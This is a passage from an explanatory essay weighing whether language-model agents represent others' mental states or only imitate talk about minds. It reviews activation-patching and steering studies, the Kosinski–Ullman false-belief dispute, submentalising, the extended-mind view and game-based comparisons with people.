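2. Where "coffee" appears, it stores the labels for Carla and her container, like a ticket pinned to a coat.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it looks for the matching labels and retrieves "second drink".
4. It uses that label to look up the word "coffee".

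To test this, Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a second story in which Carla goes first and pours tea. If the copied activations contained the answer itself, the model should have output "tea". If they contained only "first drink", it should have retrieved the first drink in the original story and output "beer". With activations copied from layers 34 to 52 of the model's 80, it output "beer", which was the right answer to neither story. From layer 56 onwards it output "tea", because by then it had already retrieved the word.

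The model uses a further step when the story specifies who can see whom. If Bob can't see Carla, he shouldn't know what she poured, so the right answer is "unknown". Copying in the activations for a sentence saying that Bob can see Carla changed the answer to the name of the drink. This is the sort of sensitivity to evidence that the second premise requires.

It is less clear that the labels represent *beliefs*. The same method could track whose coat is on which hook, and Prakash and colleagues think it plays a basic role in how models use context generally. This needn't trouble a functionalist, because people presumably use general-purpose memory to track beliefs too. The results with visibility suggest that the model treats what Bob believes differently from what is true, which is what matters.

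However, the main experiments used 80 stories at a time that the model had already answered correctly, so they show how the model succeeds but not how often. The stories also stated outright who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues warn against treating their findings as evidence of conscious reasoning.

### Reading and steering a negotiation

In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to social dialogue. They used transcripts of people dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and tried to infer each person's priorities from the activations of small Llama 3 models.

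A simple probe did badly. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it got one person's order of priorities right 10 to 28 per cent of the time, and got both people's right 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Three items have six possible orders, so guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time for one person and 3 per cent for both.

LatentQA, which trains a second copy of the model to answer questions using the first copy's activations, did much better. From the middle layers, it got 62 per cent right for one person, 70 for the other and 46 for both together. Jafari and colleagues think the simple probe failed because it used only the activations for the last word, while the information is spread over the conversation. But the second copy can also do its own reasoning, so it may have worked out the priorities from a record of what people said, as the Othello probe might have worked out the board.

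The extracted states were also inconsistent. On NegotiationToM, which uses the same kind of conversation, LatentQA got the beliefs, desires and intentions all correct in only 15.2 per cent of cases. People did so in only 43.8 per cent, so the labels are hard to agree on. The gap was much larger on FANToM, where LatentQA scored 22.8 per cent and people scored 87.5 per cent.

The researchers then altered the activations to strengthen a particular belief, desire or intention, such as that the other person badly needs water, and had the model write the next line. Three larger models judged whether the altered or the original model's line was closer to what the person in the transcript had said. The altered version won 67 per cent of the time for the 3-billion-parameter model and 63 per cent for the larger one. A result of 50 per cent would mean no difference.

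So internal states can affect a reply in a way that fits their content. But Jafari and colleagues supplied the correct mental states from the transcripts' labels, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found or used them on its own. They also acknowledge that human judges would have been more reliable.

#### A second attempt

Li, Shi and Deng (2026), in *CoSToM*, did use human judges. Their own method trains a model's early layers until a second copy can read the correct beliefs, desires and intentions from them, and then has the second copy write the reply from those activations. They compared it with LatentQA and with a fine-tuned version of MindDial, which writes its estimate of the partner's mental states as text before replying. The table gives the human ratings for 100 negotiation replies, from 0 to 1:

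| Method | Base model | Theory of mind | Coherence | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Llama-3-8B | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| LatentQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| CoSToM | Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| No steering | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| LatentQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MindDial, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
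| CoSToM | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Replies steered with LatentQA showed slightly more theory of mind than the unsteered model's, but were less coherent and less effective. This weakens Jafari and colleagues' result, although Li and colleagues had a rival method to promote. CoSToM did better on every measure with both models, and its advantage over MindDial suggests that writing out mental states isn't always the best way to use them.

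Li and colleagues conclude that models have an intrinsic capacity for theory of mind, located mainly in the early layers. Their evidence is weak. Before training, the second copy could recover desires from Llama's early layers about 40 per cent of the time, but intentions only about 15 per cent. Activations in the very first layers are also still close to the words, so the second copy was probably recovering the conversation from them and inferring the desires and intentions itself. Zhu and colleagues and Jafari and colleagues got their best results mostly from middle layers, which is more plausible for something a model has to infer.

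The second premise is therefore well supported for simple beliefs in simple stories, where researchers have changed the representations and seen the answers change. It has some support for desires and intentions in real conversations, but these studies hardly cover a partner's emotions. Nobody seems to have examined what happens inside ToMAgent while it writes about Sharon. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests altering a model's representation of another player's belief during a cooperative game, without asking the model about beliefs, and reports that no one has yet done this.

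### Replies that fit the representation

The third premise requires Keith's reply to fit the content of the paragraph about Sharon, so the reply has to depend on what the paragraph attributes to her, such as whether she knows about the blanket in the car. It isn't enough for the paragraph to influence the reply in some way. A warm paragraph about Sharon might make Keith's next line friendlier, but a paragraph about puppies might do the same.

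The behavioural evidence supports this premise in some settings but not in general. In Ackerman's game, for example, capable models usually chose the right move based on a list of what each player knew. But models can also identify a mental state and then fail to act on it. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers that its partner wants firewood and then offers water. For ToMAgent, this is the least secure of the three premises, because no one has shown that its lines of dialogue follow the paragraph it writes about its partner.

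### The model and its notebook

So far the question has been whether the *model* mentalises. Perhaps the mentaliser is instead the model together with the text it writes.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar suggestion about people in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* applies the comparison to the records that developers attach to language models.

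Clark and Chalmers set conditions for a written note to count as a belief. Otto's notes qualify because he always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there. ToMAgent's paragraph meets these conditions fairly well. It is already in the prompt, labelled as the character's own, so the model doesn't need to search for it and has little reason to doubt it.

But ToMAgent's paragraph disappears from the prompt after one line, whereas Otto's address is still in his notebook the next week. The paragraph is more like the paper someone uses for a long multiplication and then throws away. ToM-agent is a better match for Otto because it keeps a running list of guesses.

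Critics of Clark and Chalmers object that a tool can help someone think without being part of the thinking. Otto also has to understand his notes, since the address would be useless to him if he couldn't read. Likewise, writing down "frightened" won't help a model if nothing in it responds to the word as a description of Sharon. The extended view therefore can't replace the evidence from inside models.

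It does change what that evidence has to show, because a model need not have a complete picture of Sharon before it starts writing, as long as it can build one on the page and then use it. This fits Ackerman's finding that models recognised their own ignorance reliably only when they could reason in writing. Someone who needs paper to multiply large numbers can still multiply them. Similarly, a small model that needs to write a paragraph to keep track of Sharon might still be part of a system that mentalises.

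It also matters who fills in the notebook. ToMAgent writes its own paragraph, so it has a better claim to the whole process than a model that is given a ready-made list, as in Ackerman's experiment. But this holds only if ToMAgent relies on what it has written. If Keith would say the same thing whatever the paragraph contained about Sharon, the paragraph would be like a notebook that Otto never opens.

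## The argument that this is only imitation

The agent playing Keith might write "Sharon is frightened" only because people often write such things about someone who is cold in a tent at night. The case for this explanation has three premises:

1. Models learn from text that is full of talk about minds, and an agent's prompt names the kinds of mental state and asks the model to describe them.
2. A model could write apt sentences about minds using only these two resources, without representing anyone's mental states.
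3. Models fail when researchers change a story in ways that wouldn't trouble someone who was keeping track of the characters' minds.

The argument concludes that imitation explains the agent's text better than mentalising does. Because it compares two explanations, the conclusion could be wrong even if all three premises were true. The failures provide most of the support for it, since an agent that did mentalise would also have learned from text and write apt sentences.

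### Learning from talk

The claim about training and prompts is hard to dispute. Hwang and colleagues even suggest wording such as "I think Sharon believes" in their prompt, so we can learn nothing from an agent's use of that form.

Children also seem to learn about minds from talk, so learning this way doesn't make someone a mere imitator. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones et al., 2022) describes a theory that children come to understand differences between minds through conversation, verbs such as "know" and "believe", and sentences like "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies". That sentence can be true even if Fred stayed at home, so a child who understands it has to separate what Mary thinks from what happened.

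Children learn from more than words. When a parent says "You're cross because you wanted the red cup", the child feels cross and can see the cup. A language model has only the sentence, but it learns from far more text. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten, while GPT-3 learned from more than 200 billion.

To test how much can be learned from language alone, Trott and colleagues gave GPT-3 a set of 192 new passages. In one, Anna moves Sean's book from a box to a basket while Sean either watches or is out of the room. GPT-3 favoured the place where Sean would think the book was 74.5 per cent of the time, and people named it 82.7 per cent of the time. The human score excludes nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly because they wrongly answered questions about where the book actually was. With them included, 73.1 per cent of those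 who named one of the two places were right. The attentive participants are the fairer comparison, and what Sean had seen affected their answers in ways that GPT-3's predictions couldn't explain.

GPT-3 also tended to favour the book's original location after "Sean thinks the book is in the" and its current location after "Sean goes to get the book from the". This looks like imitation, because writers may tend to use "thinks" when someone is wrong, and a model can learn that pattern without using any information about Sean.

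Most current chatbots have also been trained with rewards for replies people like. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten. Models with this training did better than models trained only to predict text, and the GPT models among them often beat the children. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that rewarding cooperative replies teaches a model to take its listener into account. It may instead just teach the model to answer the question, as most of the models without this training still beat children aged seven and eight on the basic Sally and Anne test.

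### Getting the right answer by simpler means

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses "submentalising" for general-purpose processes, such as attention and memory, that produce the same behaviour as mentalising without representing anyone's mental states. For example, people take longer to count the dots on the walls of a pictured room when a figure in the room is facing only some of them. This may be because they can't ignore what the figure sees, or because the figure draws their attention to one side. Experimenters have found a similar delay with an arrow in place of the figure, which fits the second explanation.

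An agent could submentalise by associating cold nights with fear, and this would be enough to produce many of the sentences in its paragraph. Submentalising is a less plausible explanation for a sentence that depends on who was where when something happened, because the same words can appear in a story in which Sharon saw the blanket and in one in which she didn't.

François Quesque and Yves Rossetti argued in 2020 that many classic theory of mind tests for people have the same weakness, because people can pass them without representing another person's mental state. They proposed that a proper test must rule out simpler processes and require people to distinguish someone else's mental state from their own. Much of what Keith writes would fail the second requirement. He and Sharon both know there is one blanket and both want to be warm, so he could describe her mental state correctly by describing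 his own.

Trott and colleagues add that people's scores on different theory of mind tests often correlate poorly, and that some of the tests don't reliably predict social behaviour. High scores can therefore be hard to interpret. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models averaged 81 per cent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that validated those tests. Few of us would conclude from this that the models understand emotions better than people do.

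The same doubt arises about infants and animals. Fifteen-month-olds seem to pass simplified false-belief tests that measure where they look, but Heyes has explained such results by lower-level processes. A chimpanzee that takes food only when a stronger rival is facing away may understand that the rival can't see it, or may have learned that taking food is safer when the rival's back is turned. Even an infant or animal that understands other minds has to rely on what it can observe, so a single experiment rarely distinguishes between the two explanations.

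If the mere possibility of a simpler process ruled out mentalising, it would also rule it out for infants, apes and some adult behaviour. But imitation is a more serious rival explanation for language models, because developers train them to reproduce human text.

### The dispute over false-belief stories

In February 2023, Kosinski (2023) released *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, later retitled *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. A version of GPT-3.5 had solved 90 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. It seemed that either the model had theory of mind or the tests didn't measure it.

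Ullman (2023) replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* by changing details in two of Kosinski's stories. Gurney and Marsella's popcorn example comes from one of them. In Kosinski's version, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, but she reads the label. When Kosinski had the model continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99 per cent.

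Ullman made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she shouldn't believe the label, but the model still gave "chocolate" 95 per cent and "popcorn" zero. When Ullman changed the ending to "She is delighted to have found this bag. She loves eating", the model gave "popcorn" 58 per cent and "chocolate" 36. The two answers are inconsistent, because someone who loves popcorn has no reason to be delighted by a bag she thinks contains chocolate.

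Ullman originally reported that the model got this ending wrong too, but traced the difference to an accidental extra space before "Sam finds the bag". With the space, "chocolate" led by 53 per cent to 39. If the model were keeping track of Sam, a space shouldn't change its prediction about her tastes.

Some of the other changes don't depend on understanding transparent plastic. When Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the false label herself, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 87 per cent. In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out, and Ullman asked where *Mark* thinks the cat is. The model gave "basket" 99 per cent, although Mark had moved the cat himself. These are the mistakes we would expect from a model that had learned how false-belief stories usually end.

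Ullman also rejected Kosinski's claim that we must either credit the model with theory of mind or doubt the tests. A test can be uninformative about a machine, as the mirror test is about a robot that passes it, and still be informative about children, who have had far less practice with language than a model.

Later in 2023, Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes more systematically in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) report in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* that GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 each answered only 18.8 per cent of the questions about transparent containers correctly.

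#### Kosinski's stricter test

Kosinski responded with a much harder set of 40 tasks. Each task combined a false-belief story with three close variants in which the character's belief was true, and repeated all four with the objects or places swapped. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 prompts correctly. If each prompt had two equally likely answers, a model that guessed would solve about one task in 65,000.

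The older model's score fell from 90 to 20 per cent, mostly because of the true-belief stories, so Ullman was right about that model. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 per cent, about the level of six-year-old children. In one variant, a cousin tells Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and GPT-4 gave the right answer 99.6 per cent of the time. When Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a similar story about a friend, it gave the wrong answer, "chocolate", 97 per cent of the time.

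Kosinski also objected that a model might fail because it doesn't understand transparency. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't explain the mistake about Mark. His objection that Ullman had chosen a handful of examples is weaker, because a few failures on easy questions can show that a model is using the wrong method, no matter how many other questions it gets right.

GPT-4's improvement may also reflect what Hu and colleagues call "training away", in which companies update a closed model using published test questions, so that it looks more sophisticated without reasoning differently. The models Kosinski tested had learned from data collected before September 2021, which makes this less likely but may not rule out later adjustments.

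#### Comparing models with people

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining odd behaviour in stories. People and models alike did almost perfectly on false beliefs, though people have to set aside what they know, and a model with no point of view of its own may not face that difficulty. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that GPT-4 had probably seen the published tests in training. But Strachan and colleagues had also written new versions, and GPT-4 did about as well on those.

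The exception was faux pas. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that her curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that there wasn't enough information. Llama 2 70B almost always gave the right answer, that she didn't know.

Follow-up tests reversed this impression. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. They then wrote new stories, including versions in which the speaker probably did know. GPT-4 adjusted its answers, but Llama 2 answered much as it did when the story gave no indication either way. Llama 2's high score probably came from a tendency to say the speaker didn't know, and GPT-4's low score from excessive caution.

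Strachan and colleagues also tested 757 people on Ullman's kinds of alteration. The GPT models did badly, as before, but people failed half of the alterations too. This weakens the third premise as it is usually stated, because researchers had assumed that anyone with theory of mind would find the changes trivial. Some participants may have read carelessly, as many of Trott and colleagues' participants evidently did. But if people who can mentalise sometimes fail through carelessness, a model's failure doesn't prove that it can't mentalise.

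#### Finding the missing step

Pi and colleagues investigated why GPT-4 failed with transparent containers. In one of their stories, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam", and Anna is delighted to find it. The model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. They added a few words at a time to 14 such stories:

| What the story includes | GPT-4 correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20.4 |
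| Anyone can see inside it | 20.4 |
| Anna looks at the container | 40.4 |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | 27.1 |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | 55.7 |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 89.6 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the label misled the model in most versions. GPT-4 seems mainly to have failed to infer that a character who looked at something also recognised it. When the story stated this, GPT-4 could usually work out what Anna wanted.

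Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but fell short of robust, human-like theory of mind. That seems right. Working out what people know from what they can see is part of theory of mind, so GPT-4's mistake wasn't just about plastic. But a model that only copied the usual ending should have kept choosing the label.

### Newer models and unfamiliar tests

These results all come from models that are now old. Retesting newer ones on Ullman's stories is only partly informative, because the stories have been online since 2023. According to the post *A T-o-M test*, Claude 3 Opus answered the transparent-bag story correctly when GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 still got it wrong, but Claude might have learned from discussions of the example.

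Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (August 2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead of stories to compare 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is an algorithm that predicts the employee's choices, taking into account how the employee will react to the employer's choices. An employee who always shirks is therefore easy to catch.

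Some models also played with a prompt that asked them to predict the employer's choice first, which resembles asking an agent to write about its partner before speaking. These are the average payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Player | Choosing directly | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
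| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Without the extra prompt, GPT-5 did about as well as people, and GPT-4.1 did too when given the prompt. Sohail and colleagues also fitted several formulas to the players' choices. The same formula fitted people and GPT-5 best. It describes a player who considers how the opponent will react, and Sohail and colleagues regard this as a sign of mentalising.

At least some of the gain from predicting first probably came from the models becoming less predictable. All three earned more, but only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse. When choosing directly, DeepSeek had shirked in nearly every round. The prompt to predict first made it vary its choices, and groups that switched more often generally earned more. It would have been useful to compare this prompt with one that told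 the models to vary their choices.

The other game was rock, paper, scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, against three algorithms that reasoned about the player to different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it was the only kind of player that did better as its opponents became more sophisticated. DeepSeek did worse than people. GPT-5's results are much stronger than those of Llama 2, which, as described earlier, could hardly exploit an opponent that always made the same move.

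GPT-5 had some advantages over people, who had to remember the last ten rounds and choose within three seconds. The models saw a written record of those rounds. Players who judged their opponent's depth correctly didn't score significantly higher. Even so, a player can't win at J, Q and Z by repeating what people write about feelings. A sceptic would have to argue that GPT-5 was good at predicting sequences of moves, which is closer to submentalising than to imitating talk.

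Ackerman's game also gives some evidence that the leading models track what other players believe. The argument from failures is therefore much weaker against the best current models than it was in 2023. It is still strong against small models like those used in ToMAgent, as Llama-3.1-8B's answers about Mary and the mouldy Pringles showed.

### Imitation that needs a model of minds

An agent could be imitating and mentalising at the same time, although the two have so far appeared as alternatives. Someone can forge a signature without knowing anything about its owner, but they would have to be good at chess to imitate a champion's moves in positions that neither of them has seen before.

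Kosinski argues that, because human writing is full of characters who believe different things, a language model that kept track of those beliefs would predict the next words better. Suppose Keith says, "There's another blanket in the car." Sharon might reply "I know, I packed it" or "Why didn't you tell me?" A model could better predict which if it tracked whether she already knew about the blanket. On this view, training to imitate could produce mentalising, much as Othello-GPT came to represent the board by learning to predict moves.

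Training doesn't necessarily teach a model to reason about minds. It favours whatever reduces errors, and a rule like "people believe labels" works in nearly every story that mentions a label, so replacing it with something better would reduce errors very little. Ullman suggests that a model might cover so many possible examples that it rarely fails, without ever learning to reason about minds.

A model probably keeps track of beliefs in some situations and relies on habits in others. This would explain why GPT-4 could pass most of Kosinski's controls and still be misled by the label on a transparent tub of ice cream. It also fits the finding that models have internal representations of characters' beliefs, which researchers have found mostly in simple stories. The argument's premises about training and apt sentences are true but compatible with mentalising, so the claim that an agent is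 *only* imitating depends on how it fails.

### How to tell the difference

Trott and colleagues recommend an approach that the philosopher Marta Halina proposed for animals. A chimpanzee's rival might not see food because its eyes are closed, its head is turned or a barrier is in the way. These situations look different but have the same effect on what the rival knows. An animal that treats them alike across many experiments is probably responding to the fact that the rival can't see the food.

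The same idea would work for Keith's agent. Sharon could find out about the second blanket by packing it, spotting it through the car window or reading a list. In each case, Keith's paragraph should reflect that she knows about it. A researcher could add cases with similar wording in which she doesn't find out, such as Keith mentioning the blanket while she is asleep. An agent that relied on wording would confuse some of these cases, but one that tracked what Sharon could have learned would tell them apart.

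The agent's mistakes would also help distinguish imitation from mentalising. If the agent is imitating, its errors should depend on the story's wording, and it might, for instance, favour whatever was mentioned last. If it is mentalising imperfectly, it should make more errors as the situation gets harder to follow, as people do. Making that comparison would require giving people the same stories, which Strachan and colleagues' results show is worthwhile.

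Giving Sharon an unusual motive would also help. If she wants Keith to keep the blanket so that he will owe her a favour, the agent can't describe her correctly by drawing on what campers typically want or on Keith's own feelings. Researchers could combine these stories with the experiments described earlier that alter a model's activations or its mental-state text.

Publishing a set of altered stories would reduce its value as a test, because a future model could learn to pass it, which would leave the original question unanswered. Ullman gave this as a reason for not publishing a systematic way to generate such stories.
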